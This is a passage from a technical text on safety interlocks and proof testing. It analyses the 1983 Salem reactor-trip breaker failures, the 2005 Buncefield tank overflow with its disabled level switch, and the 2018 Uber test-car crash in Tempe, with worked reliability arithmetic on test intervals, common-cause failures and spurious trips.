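Westinghouse had seen this problem nearly ten years earlier. After a breaker at another plant stuck in December 1973, it advised owners to clean the breakers regularly, at first every six months, and to lubricate the latch lightly. PSE&G told the NRC it had been unaware of this advice. The Franklin Research Center, an NRC consultant whose report Dircks attaches, found no sign that Salem's breakers had been lubricated between about 1972 and January 1983. Of the 28 plants with these breakers, 7 had not followed the advice.

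After the January failure at the second reactor, PSE&G had the Unit 1 attachments cleaned and lubricated, but with a product that Westinghouse had not recommended. The breakers were missing from PSE&G's master list of equipment, and maintenance staff wrongly classed the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance department never reviewed it. Both breakers worked on 20 February but failed two days later.

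The investigators disagreed about wear. Westinghouse found no excessive wear and blamed maintenance. Franklin found rough latch surfaces and a groove worn into a spring, and NRC staff concluded that wear, accelerated by poor lubrication, was the main cause. Westinghouse and Franklin may have disagreed partly because they examined different attachments. Westinghouse had one from Unit 1, while Franklin took most of its evidence from one at Unit 2. Someone had also lubricated and handled the Unit 1 attachment after the failure, which could have removed evidence of friction. Westinghouse acknowledged this. It also had a commercial interest in clearing its design.

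Investigators also disagreed about whether the devices had operated too seldom or too often. According to NRC's analysis of the January failure, the breaker moved so rarely that dirt built up. Franklin's investigator suspected the same thing until he learned how often the breakers had moved. He thought an undervoltage attachment in ordinary industrial use might operate 20 or 30 times in its life. At Salem it operated about 50 times a year, or perhaps 400 to 500 times in total. The two explanations have opposite implications for testing, because more tests would keep dirt from building up on the latch but would also wear it out if it was dry.

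Keeping the undervoltage attachments constantly energised may also have contributed. NRC staff thought heat from the coil might help explain why these attachments failed more often than shunt trips. At Unit 1, an inverter was also blowing hot air into the breaker cabinets. Years of heat and friction had made the attachment less likely to move when the power went off, as it needed to.

### How often to test the pair

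PSE&G proposed to test the undervoltage attachments every 31 days instead of every 62, and the shunt trips every 7 days. An NRC memorandum, Houston (1983), *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, checks these intervals with the arithmetic of hidden failures. It starts from the goal that the automatic trip should fail on no more than 3 in 100,000 demands (a PFD of 3 × 10⁻⁵).

For a single device, the PFD is λτ/2, where λ is the rate of hidden failures and τ the test interval. For a pair, suppose that both breakers have just passed a test. After a time t, each has failed with probability λt. If the failures are independent, both have failed with probability λ²t². The average over the test interval is

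PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λ²t² dt = λ²τ²/3

Squaring the single-device average would give λ²τ²/4, which is too low. Both breakers are most likely to have failed near the end of the interval, so their failures tend to coincide even if neither influences the other. The difference, λ²τ²/12, is the covariance from the comparison of controllers and interlocks.

Houston made the calculation in two ways:

1. He treated the pair as one device. Westinghouse reactors in the United States had run for about 250 reactor-years with one failure of the pair, the one at Salem, so λ = 1/250 = 0.004 a year. Setting λτ/2 equal to 3 × 10⁻⁵ gives τ = 0.015 years, or about 6 days.
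2. He treated the breakers as independent. The records showed 21 failures of individual breakers in 220 reactor-years, so λ = 0.095 a year. Setting λ²τ²/3 equal to 3 × 10⁻⁵ gives τ = 0.099 years, or about 35 days.

Houston thought these results tended to support PSE&G's proposed intervals of 7 and 31 days. But the match was a coincidence, because PSE&G had proposed one interval for each of two devices, while Houston's intervals were alternative answers to the same question.

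The second calculation also overlooks that each reactor had two trip breakers, so 220 reactor-years were 440 breaker-years. The failure rate per breaker was therefore about 0.048 a year, and the test interval should have been about 73 days. The choice of failure data affected the interval even more. Houston noted that Westinghouse's own figures would have required a test only every two and a half years. He called his models preliminary and possibly "grossly oversimplified", and said the second one left out common causes of failure.

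### The beta factor

The two breakers at Salem failed from common causes. Both worked correctly on 20 February, and both had failed by 22 February. If the breakers had been independent, the probability of this would have been less than one in three million, even at Houston's higher failure rate.

Engineers often allow for common causes with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a device's failures that also disable its partner. The pair then has two ways to fail. Each breaker may fail for its own reasons, at a rate of (1 − β)λ, or one cause may disable both, at a rate of βλ:

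PFD ≈ (1 − β)²λ²τ²/3 + βλτ/2

The shared term has the same form as the single-device formula because the second breaker does not prevent a shared failure. With Houston's rate of 0.095 a year and an assumed β of 0.1, the results for different test intervals are as follows.

| Test interval | Independent failures | Shared failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 days | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
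| 31 days | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 days | 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

With tests every 62 days, shared failures contribute more than ten times as much to the total as independent ones, although only one failure in ten is shared. Halving the test interval cuts the independent term to a quarter but the shared term only to a half. Even weekly tests would miss the NRC's goal by a factor of three, and reaching it would take a test about every two days. Adding a third identical breaker at the 62-day interval would lower the total by only 8%, because it would nearly eliminate the independent term but leave the shared one unchanged.

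Testing the breakers alternately halves the shared term without any extra tests, but only if staff who find one failed breaker immediately test the other. Salem already alternated, testing one breaker each month, so each was tested every two months. With this schedule, a shared failure stays hidden for at most about 31 days, because the next test of either breaker reveals it.

The value of β is hard to establish. Houston's two rates imply about 0.04 (0.004 divided by 0.095), or about 0.08 with the failure rate counted per breaker. Either estimate rests on a single shared failure, and Houston noted that some people would count Salem as two, which would double the estimate. NRC's later analysis of the Salem events uses a higher figure, a 0.19 probability that the second breaker fails if the first has failed. It gives the first breaker a failure probability of 0.0015, so both fail on about 2.8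 demands in 10,000, more than 100 times as often as independent breakers would.

### When more testing reduces protection

Shortening the test interval reduces shared failures only in proportion, so a large reduction requires much more frequent testing. However, Houston thought that weekly testing might be counterproductive. During a test, staff put a bypass breaker into service so that the reactor could keep running. The bypass breaker and the remaining trip breaker both took their signals from the same set of logic, so one fault in that logic could prevent an automatic trip during the test. Staff might also fail to restore the system properly afterwards, as happened at the Buncefield fuel depot.

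A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose that a test disables a device for a time d. The device is then unavailable for a fraction d/τ of the time because of testing, in addition to its hidden failures:

PFD ≈ λτ/2 + d/τ

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks, and their sum is lowest when τ = √(2d/λ). The device in the earlier example has 0.01 hidden failures a year. If each test disables it for an hour, the best interval is about 55 days, which gives a PFD of 0.0015. Yearly tests give 0.0051 and weekly tests 0.0060, so weekly testing is slightly worse than yearly testing. At Salem, a test weakened the protection without removing it, so the best interval would have been shorter.

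Testing also causes wear, which this model ignores. From August 1982, PSE&G had used the shunt trip to open the breakers every week. The undervoltage attachment stayed energised during these tests, but the breaker's movement jolted it. Franklin suspected that the jolts had nicked the latch surfaces and added to the friction. If so, testing the shunt trip helped to disable the undervoltage attachment. The tests also could not show whether the attachment worked, because the shunt trip would have opened the breaker even if the attachment had jammed.

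NRC staff rejected weekly tests of the shunt trip. PSE&G eventually agreed to test the undervoltage attachments every month, and to test both devices before each reactor start-up unless it had tested them within the previous 24 hours.

### Changes after Salem

In July 1983, the NRC sent all reactor owners a list of required actions, Generic Letter 83-28, which NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* summarises. The main equipment change required in Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors was to make the automatic signal operate the shunt trip as well. This change would have opened both breakers at Salem on 22 February.

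The benefit is limited because both devices lift the same bar on the same breaker, so a jammed breaker mechanism or a pair of welded contacts would defeat both. Houston reports that the undervoltage mechanism caused over 70% of known breaker failures. If the shunt trip covered all of these and never failed itself, the failure rate in the beta-factor example would drop from 0.095 to about 0.029 a year. With tests every 62 days and the same β, the shared term would fall from 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. This is a larger reduction than halving the test interval would give, but the result is still eight times the NRC's goal. NRC staff also proposed amending the rule on failures to scram to require more diversity in Westinghouse's design.

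Giving a breaker two different trip devices makes it easier to overlook a failure in one of them. When one signal operates both, a breaker with a jammed undervoltage attachment still opens, and the trip looks normal. The Therac-20's interlocks hid a software fault in much the same way. The NRC therefore required plant owners to test each trip path separately while the reactor was running.

Equipment also had to be tested after maintenance. At Salem, one successful operation after the January servicing would have proved little, because a sticky latch may work one day and jam the next. When Franklin's investigators fitted a used attachment to a breaker, it failed to open the breaker twice, then worked every time after that. For the new attachments, the NRC required 25 successful operations at the manufacturer and ten more on the breaker, with half an hour between those ten so the device could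 return to its normal condition. A latch that sticks at random on one operation in ten has a 90% chance of passing one test but only a 2.5% chance of passing 35 in a row.

Measurements can reveal deterioration before a breaker fails outright. A healthy breaker of one General Electric type opens in less than a tenth of a second. In tests that the NRC ordered at other plants in March 1983, three such breakers at Maine Yankee took 1.9, 2.7 and 10.3 seconds. They would have passed a test that recorded only whether they opened. After cleaning and lubrication, all three opened in normal time. The NRC suggested tracking trip times as an early warning. At Salem, it required PSE&G to measure the force of each undervoltage attachment every six months, and to declare the breaker inoperable if that force was less than twice what was needed to lift its trip bar. PSE&G also had to work out how many operations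 the breakers could withstand, so that it could replace them before they wore out.

PSE&G also changed its operating procedure. Operators had to trip the reactor by hand as soon as the panels showed an automatic trip demand, without first evaluating the state of the plant. If the automatic system failed, the manual command would activate the shunt trip within seconds. But a prompt manual command can also conceal an automatic failure, so the new procedure recreated the conditions of 22 February on every trip.

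The times on the printout therefore became more important, and Generic Letter 83-28 required every owner to have a programme for analysing unplanned shutdowns before restarting. At Salem, two senior operators had to review the printout, the recorder charts and the alarms, including any expected alarms that had not appeared. An instrument specialist who knew how quickly each component should respond also had to read the printout before the reactor could restart. If the cause of a trip was unclear, or anyone doubted that the equipment had worked properly, the reactor had to stay shut down until the plant's safety committee reviewed the case. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, now automates a similar analysis after every beam dump.

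## Buncefield 2005: an independent switch left disabled after a test

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, north of London. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. The tank had a separate high-level switch that should have stopped the filling. Contractors tested this switch periodically, but they left it unable to act. British regulators had to wait until the criminal trials had ended to publish the full causes, which appeared in 2011 in the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Competent Authority's *Buncefield*.

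### The overflow

Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres, and a pipeline had been delivering unleaded petrol to it since 6.50 the previous evening. A gauge measured the level, and a computer in the control room displayed it and sounded alarms at three heights. The independent switch sat above all three. It should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded its own alarm.

At 3.05 am the gauge stuck, so the display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. All three alarms used the gauge's reading, so none sounded, and the supervisors usually waited for an alarm before acting. The petrol rose past the independent switch, which did nothing, and by 5.37 it was spilling from vents in the roof. A cloud of vapour spread through the still air until it was about 360 metres across. At 6.01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which also started a water pump, and a spark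 from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped.

The displayed level in Tank 912 stayed the same for two and a half hours while the tank was filling, which a supervisor could have noticed. But the only screen could show just one tank fully at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. The supervisors also had no display of the pipeline's flow rate, and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Nobody had ever connected the emergency stop button on the screen, and several supervisors did not know this.

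### A gauge that had stuck 14 times

The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. Other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never established the cause. The supervisors did not enter these failures in the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. One supervisor asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable.

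Fourteen failures in 102 days is a rate of about 50 a year. If the supervisors caught 49 out of 50 before the tank overfilled, the independent switch would face one demand a year. With a switch that had a PFD of 0.005, the tank would overflow from this cause once in 200 years, but with a disabled switch it would overflow every year. Managers never considered the problems with the gauge and the switch together. The Competent Authority found that the poor gauge had made the site rely more on the switch, which was often inoperable, and that the inoperable switch had made the site rely more on the gauge.

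Later versions of the gauging software could sound an alarm if the level reading stayed the same while the tank was supposed to be filling. That check would have detected the gauge's failure.

### The lever and the padlock

A lid floated on the petrol inside the tank, and a weight hung above it from the switch. If the lid rose high enough, it would lift the weight, which would raise a magnet. The magnet would operate a reed switch (a pair of sealed contacts that respond to magnetism), which would start the shutdown. A lever on the outside let staff test the switch without filling the tank to a dangerous level.

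| Position of the lever | Effect on Tank 912's switch |
|---|---|
| Horizontal | Normal operation: a rising lid triggers the shutdown |
| Raised | Test: the lever lifts the magnet, as a rising lid would |
| Lowered | Disabled: a rising lid has no effect |

The lever had a lowered position because customers could also install the switch to detect a low level, and they would then lower the lever to test it. That position served no purpose on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, and without the padlock the lever could drop under its own weight.

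Motherwell's staff seem to have thought that the padlock was there to prevent tampering, so they installed the switch without it. After each test, they left the lever either in the lowered position or free to fall into it.

The next test could not reveal that the switch was disabled. The technician began by raising the lever, which lifted the magnet and set off the alarm wherever the lever had been beforehand. The switch passed, and when the technician let go, the lever could drop again. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warned other depots in July 2006, after investigators had examined the switch. An amended version of that warning, HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), explains that a switch with an unsecured lever could appear to work normally in a test and still be inoperative in service.

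HSE adds that these switches were normally de-energise-to-trip. That protects against a broken wire, but a lowered lever left the current flowing and the circuit in its healthy state.

The lever test also left out the floating lid. The technician operated the lever by hand, so the test gave no evidence that the lid would reach the weight and lift it. For example, it would not have detected a sunken lid.

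The gauge and the switch had separate sensors, so a single stuck part could not disable both. But the same contractor, Motherwell, worked on both. Motherwell did not find out why the gauge kept sticking and did not understand how the switch worked.

### What the companies failed to pass on

TAV Engineering designed, made and supplied the switch. On an earlier model, the test handle rested in a notch, which held it in place even without a padlock. A redesign in 1996 replaced the handle with a larger lever and removed the notch, which made the padlock essential. TAV's instructions still described the padlock as a security feature. TAV told users to lock the lever again after a test but didn't explain what would happen if they left it unlocked. The Competent Authority concluded that a rigorous review of the design change could have eliminated the fault at an early stage. TAV also knew that its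 customers used these switches at hazardous sites, and it should have asked Motherwell what this one was for.

Motherwell ordered the switch without properly establishing what the tank needed. It did not obtain the necessary technical data from TAV, so it had none to give to the site. The Competent Authority thought Motherwell's highly experienced staff should have known better, even though they were entitled to expect the information from TAV.

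The site belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd, a joint venture of Total and Chevron. The company had a board but no employees, and Total's staff ran the site. None of them knew that the padlock had to go back on after a test. The site's safety report required a formal review whenever somebody replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out when Motherwell fitted the new switch in July 2004. Such a review would typically have asked whether the testing procedure needed to change. Total's manual called for a list of safety-critical parts, but the site's list was inaccurate. Auditors had checked that the site had a safety management system, but not whether anyone used it.

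An instruction to refit a padlock is easy to ignore if the reader thinks the padlock only keeps out vandals and the site already has a fence. The technician on the tank roof needed to know what the padlock was for, but TAV did not supply that explanation with the switch.

In 2010, a court fined TAV and Motherwell £1,000 each, and fined Total £2.6 million for safety and pollution offences. TAV has since added a pin that stops the lever from falling below the horizontal. Like the terminals the FDA suggested for microwave ovens, the pin makes the mistake physically impossible, even for a technician who has never heard of the problem.

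### The arithmetic of an imperfect test

The formula λτ/2 assumes that a proof test reveals every hidden fault. Let C be the share of dangerous hidden failures that the test can reveal, known as the proof test coverage. The remaining share, 1 − C, accumulates until somebody replaces or completely overhauls the device, after a time T. The 61508 Association calls these residual failures. Each group contributes its own rate multiplied by half the time for which its faults can stay hidden:

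PFD ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2

Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, give the same formula, with T as the interval between perfect tests.

If the yearly test of the earlier example device (λ = 0.01 a year) reveals 80% of the hidden faults, and the owner replaces the device after 15 years, the first term is 0.8 × 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.004 and the second is 0.2 × 0.01 × 15 / 2 = 0.015. The PFD is therefore 0.019, nearly four times the 0.005 for a perfect test, which moves the device from the SIL 2 band to the SIL 1 band. The test misses only a fifth of the faults, but these contribute almost four-fifths of the PFD because they stay hidden for much longer.

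| Test interval | Coverage | Replacement after | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | (no effect) | 0.005 |
| 1 year | 80% | 15 years | 0.019 |
| 1 month | 80% | 15 years | 0.015 |
| 1 year | 80% | 5 years | 0.009 |
| 1 year | 95% | 15 years | 0.0085 |

Testing twelve times as often reduces the PFD by only about a fifth. Improving the test to reveal 95% of the faults reduces the PFD by more than half, as does replacing the device every five years.

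The PFD also rises steadily over the device's life, which the average doesn't show. It is about 0.005 in the first year, as it would be with a perfect test, and about 0.033 in the fifteenth, even if the device has passed every test. These figures assume a constant failure rate, and wear would raise the PFD further.

C is harder to establish than the other quantities. Green and Bell recommend listing every way each component can fail and working out whether the test would reveal it. The common gaps they mention include tests that do not reproduce normal operating conditions, that leave out the narrow pipes connecting an instrument to the process (which can block), or that do not check whether a valve closes completely. Such a list can include only failures that the people writing it have thought of. At Buncefield, a list might have credited the lever test with checking the reed switch and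 the alarm circuit, but still omitted the possibility of a lowered lever.

### When the test itself disables the device

The formula leaves out any damage the test does. Suppose each test has a 2% chance of leaving the device disabled until the next test. The device is then disabled 2% of the time on average, which adds about 0.02 to the PFD and brings the total to about 0.039. Most of the risk now comes from two sources that are not included in λτ/2.

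The device spends 2% of its time disabled whether it is tested weekly or yearly. Weekly tests give the staff more opportunities to make the mistake than yearly tests do, but each mistake lasts a week instead of a year. At Salem, by contrast, the outage ended with the test, so longer intervals reduced the total outage time.

The calculation assumes that each test undoes any mistake made in the previous one and brings a new 2% risk of disabling the device. But if a technician bends a float while opening its housing, later tests that start at the electrical contacts will not reveal the damage. With lasting damage of this kind, the chance that the device is disabled grows with every test, reaching about 26% after 15, and frequent testing does more harm than good.

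A figure of 2% may be right for slips, such as forgetting a step, but not for Buncefield, where the staff left the padlock off at every test because they had misunderstood its purpose. Whenever the lever was down, the switch was certain to fail on demand, and no calculation from failure rates would have predicted that.

### Testing from the liquid to the valve

An end-to-end test changes the quantity that the sensor measures and checks that the final element puts the plant into its safe state. On Tank 912, the technicians would have lifted the weight from below, as the rising lid would have done, and confirmed that the pipeline valves closed. If they had done this before touching the lever, a lowered lever would have made the test fail.

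Few plants can run such a test often. Closing the valves interrupts production, and raising a tank's contents to the danger level creates the hazard the interlock is meant to prevent. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems* reports that EEMUA 242, an industry guide to proof testing, considers an end-to-end test with the plant out of service ideal, but that operating constraints may rarely allow it. Many sites therefore test the sensor, the logic and the valve separately. At Buncefield, the monthly test covered the alarms, while the actual shutdown was tested once a year, from only one tank. Separate tests can miss a fault where two parts connect, such as a wire from the logic to the wrong valve, unless each test overlaps with the next.

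Even a complete end-to-end test gives evidence only about the conditions it was run under. A valve that closes in still liquid may not close against full flow. Redundant channels also need separate tests, as at Salem. The test also can't show whether the technicians put everything back correctly afterwards.

The current British guidance is HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical/Specialist Industry*, last updated in March 2023. It acknowledges that some components cannot be tested, because the test would destroy them (a canister of explosion-suppressing powder, for example) or expose workers to other dangers. It therefore relates the tests to the plant's PFD calculation, which typically assumes that they reveal all the hidden faults at the stated interval. If the real tests reveal fewer, the interlock provides less protection than the plant has claimed.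 HSE's inspectors use the guidance to judge whether a site follows good practice.

HSE's *Functional safety* explains that the benchmark behind it is IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. Under HSE's *Discipline guidance*, the safety reports that major hazard sites must submit should give the frequency of the proof tests and explain how the site arrived at it. A site that tests yearly only because the annual shutdown is convenient would have trouble justifying that interval.

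### Moving a valve part of the way

A valve that stays open for years can seize, but closing it fully to test it would stop the plant. A partial-stroke test moves the valve a short distance and back, so production can continue. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses invented failure rates to calculate the benefit for a valve that has to close on demand.

| Failure | Rate per year | Does a partial stroke reveal it? |
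|---|---|---|
| Solenoid fails to release the valve | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve does not close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown failures | 0.006 | No |

The plant shuts down for a full test every four years. Without partial strokes, the PFD is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. With a partial stroke every three months, the faults it reveals contribute 0.009 × 0.25 / 2, or about 0.001, and the others contribute 0.007 × 4 / 2 = 0.014. The total of 0.015 is less than half the original figure. Even with a partial stroke every hour, the PFD would not fall below 0.014.

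In this example, a partial stroke test reveals 56% of the failures, weighted by failure rate. It shows that the valve has not seized open and that the solenoid can release it, but not that the valve would close fully or seal. The largest entry in HSE's table is for failures that nobody has identified, and a cautious engineer assumes that the test misses all of them.

HSE also warns against judging such a valve by its most frequent test. Demands have to be much rarer than full tests, which here happen every four years. If a demand came every two years, it would usually come before the full test that could reveal a leak in the valve.

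### Confirming that the device is back in service

A proof test ends when the device can act again, which may be some time after the alarm has sounded. *How to develop SIF proof tests*, an article in the trade magazine Control Global, therefore includes both taking the system out of service and returning it to service among the steps a test procedure has to cover.

After a test, staff need a sign that the device is back in service, one that would be missing if it were still disabled. For a level transmitter, the sign could be a reading that matches a second instrument once the technician has reopened the connection to the tank. For a lever, it could be a contact that closes only in the normal position, or a key that the technician can remove only when the lever is in that position.

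Green and Bell recommend recording the device's condition before and after the technician works on it. The technician has to make the first record before anyone touches or adjusts anything. At Buncefield, an entry reading "lever down on arrival" would have been a sign that the switch had been disabled since the previous test. The record should also note whether the interlock would have worked if a demand had come. Otherwise, a technician may free a stuck part, test it successfully and enter a pass, and the dangerous failure will be missing from the data that engineers later use to estimate λ.

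If a second person checks every restoration and catches nine mistakes out of ten, the contribution from test mistakes falls from 0.02 to 0.002, and the total PFD falls from 0.039 to about 0.021. Testing more often could not achieve this. But a second technician who has read the same instructions is likely to share the same misunderstanding, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same errors while working on separate coasts. Two of Motherwell's staff could have inspected the lever and signed the form in good faith. The contact, the key and TAV's pin are more reliable because they don't depend on what anyone believes about the padlock.

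Some designs avoid part of the problem by replacing the switch. According to Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield*, the official investigation board called for more advanced sensors that fail safe in place of simple high-level switches.

### Keeping track of bypasses

Staff sometimes have to disable, or bypass, an interlock for a test, a repair or a start-up. A lowered lever is in effect an unrecorded bypass. A useful bypass record states who disabled the device and why, when it must return to service, and what protects the plant in the meantime. In its 2006 alert, HSE suggested close supervision and dipping (measuring the tank level by hand) where a depot could not confirm that its switches worked.

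Buncefield needed such records before the new switch arrived. By the first week of April 2004, staff knew that the old switch on Tank 912 did not work, but the site kept using the tank and did not have a new switch until 1 July. The outage lasted at least 85 days, or 23% of the year. Because the tank stayed in use, the whole outage counts towards the average PFD, even though staff knew about the fault. The outage alone gives an average PFD of 0.23 for 2004, about twelve times the 0.019 that the imperfect test produces. Tank 911, a very busy petrol tank, had also operated without a working switch, for at least nine months.

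The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, suggests that companies count how many safety-critical devices are bypassed or out of service, and how many of those are overdue for return. The second count is particularly useful because a bypass is easy to forget once it is no longer needed. Both counts include only devices that someone has recorded as bypassed or out of service. They would have revealed the missing switches of 2004, but not the lowered lever of 2005, because everyone involved believed the switch was in service.

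## Tempe 2018: a test vehicle whose separate emergency braking was switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to step in, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

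The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), identifies the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor handling of risk as a contributing factor. It also concludes that switching off the Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection.

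The Volvo's system, sold as City Safety, had to recognise pedestrians with a camera and a radar. That is much harder than sensing an open oven door, and engineers often use machine learning for it. City Safety is therefore better described as a guard, a separate protective system that may contain learned parts. But the same problem arises when either a guard or a plain interlock shares a brake with the controller.

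### From first detection to impact

Uber's car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
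| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; the system plans a gradual slowdown |
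| 0.02 | | The operator begins to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The driving system predicted each object's movement from its label and its past positions. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. This happened repeatedly with a woman walking steadily across the road. The system also was not designed to anticipate people crossing outside crosswalks. It could have predicted her crossing only by consistently tracking her as a pedestrian, and it never labeled her as one. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

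### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this pause, but nothing alerted her to it. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause to keep false alarms from setting off extreme manoeuvres.

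If the danger remained after the pause, the car braked up to its limits only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

A rough estimate based on the NTSB's speeds suggests that removing the pause alone would have helped only slightly. When the pause began, the car was doing 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, because at 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Also braking at once, but with the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

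That left the operator as the last protection. She spent 34% of the moving part of the trip looking down towards the phone, so if a hazard arose at a random moment, the chance that she would be looking away was about one in three. That is a PFD of 0.34, well outside even the SIL 1 band. Until autumn 2017 a second employee also rode in each car, mainly to record events, but Uber merged the two jobs so that it could run more cars. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer.

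### Why the factory braking was off

Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for not running Volvo's City Safety and Uber's driving system at the same time. The two systems' radars worked on the same frequencies, so either system might well misread the other's signals. The brake module, which carries out braking commands, also had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Volvo therefore let Uber design the car so that engaging Uber's system turned City Safety off.

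Both problems were real, but turning City Safety off under computer control meant that its probability of failure on demand (PFD) was one whenever the developmental AI controller was driving. It still worked when a person drove, so a technician who tested it in manual mode would have found no fault, much as the lever test at Buncefield passed a disabled switch.

Concern about needless braking also influenced how Uber handled emergencies. KQED reported at the time that, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber's cars did not make emergency braking manoeuvres while under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

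### What the Volvo's braking might have done

Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety active. Volvo knew the car's position and speed, and used the videos to construct 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. Each variation assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant pace, that the sensors were ideal and that the driver did nothing. City Safety detected the danger at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact.

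The car avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations by slowing down enough for the pedestrian to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo did not weight the variations by how likely they were, so this does not mean she had an 85% chance of living unharmed. Real sensors at night would also do worse than ideal ones, and the car was travelling at the top of City Safety's range for pedestrians, which NTSB gives as 43 mph. Volvo also had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, repeated the crash on a closed course with the same car model and speed, using a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

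City Safety would have started braking only about 0.2 seconds before Uber's system detected the emergency. Most of its advantage came from braking hard immediately, even when braking might not prevent the collision. Its earlier warning, 2.5 seconds before impact, might have helped less. By NTSB's figures, the operator had to be braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time, so the warning would have left her about half a second to look up, understand and react.

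### Why most emergency stops are false alarms

A guard can miss a real emergency or brake when there is none, which is called a spurious trip. Making the guard more sensitive reduces misses but increases spurious trips. Because real emergencies are rare, spurious trips can far outnumber real ones even if the guard is very accurate.

Let p be the share of situations that are real emergencies, s the probability that the guard brakes in one, and f the probability that it brakes in a harmless situation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given trip is justified is

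P(emergency | trip) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a guard assesses ten situations a mile, such as a person near the kerb or a car edging out of a driveway, and one in a million is a real emergency that the controller has failed to handle, or one every 100,000 miles. If the guard catches 99% of these emergencies and wrongly brakes in one harmless situation in 10,000, it will be wrong 99% of the times it brakes.

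| Setting | Emergencies caught | False alarms, per harmless situation | Spurious trips per 100,000 miles | Missed emergencies per 100,000 miles | Share of trips that are spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Middle | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 92% |
| Cautious | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |

The best setting depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless stop. Moving from the cautious to the middle setting adds 9 needless stops and prevents 0.4 missed emergencies, or about 23 needless stops for each missed emergency prevented. Moving from the middle to the sensitive setting adds 1,000 needless stops for each one prevented. If a missed emergency is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, the middle setting is best, although more than nine in ten of its stops will be needless.

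The people who work with such a guard see little of this. An engineer who drives 10,000 miles with the sensitive setting can expect ten violent, unnecessary stops and has a 90% chance of meeting no real emergency. To the engineer, the guard seems to do only harm, so there is pressure to delay it, make it less sensitive or switch it off. Uber responded to this pressure with its one-second pause.

Improving the AI controller increases the pressure. If a better controller leaves only one emergency per million miles for the guard, the sensitive setting will produce about 1,000 spurious trips for every real one, even though the guard has not changed. Because fewer emergencies now reach the guard, a less sensitive setting may even be right. But choosing one requires an estimate of how many emergencies the guard would miss, which a log of spurious stops does not contain.

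### Two systems on one brake

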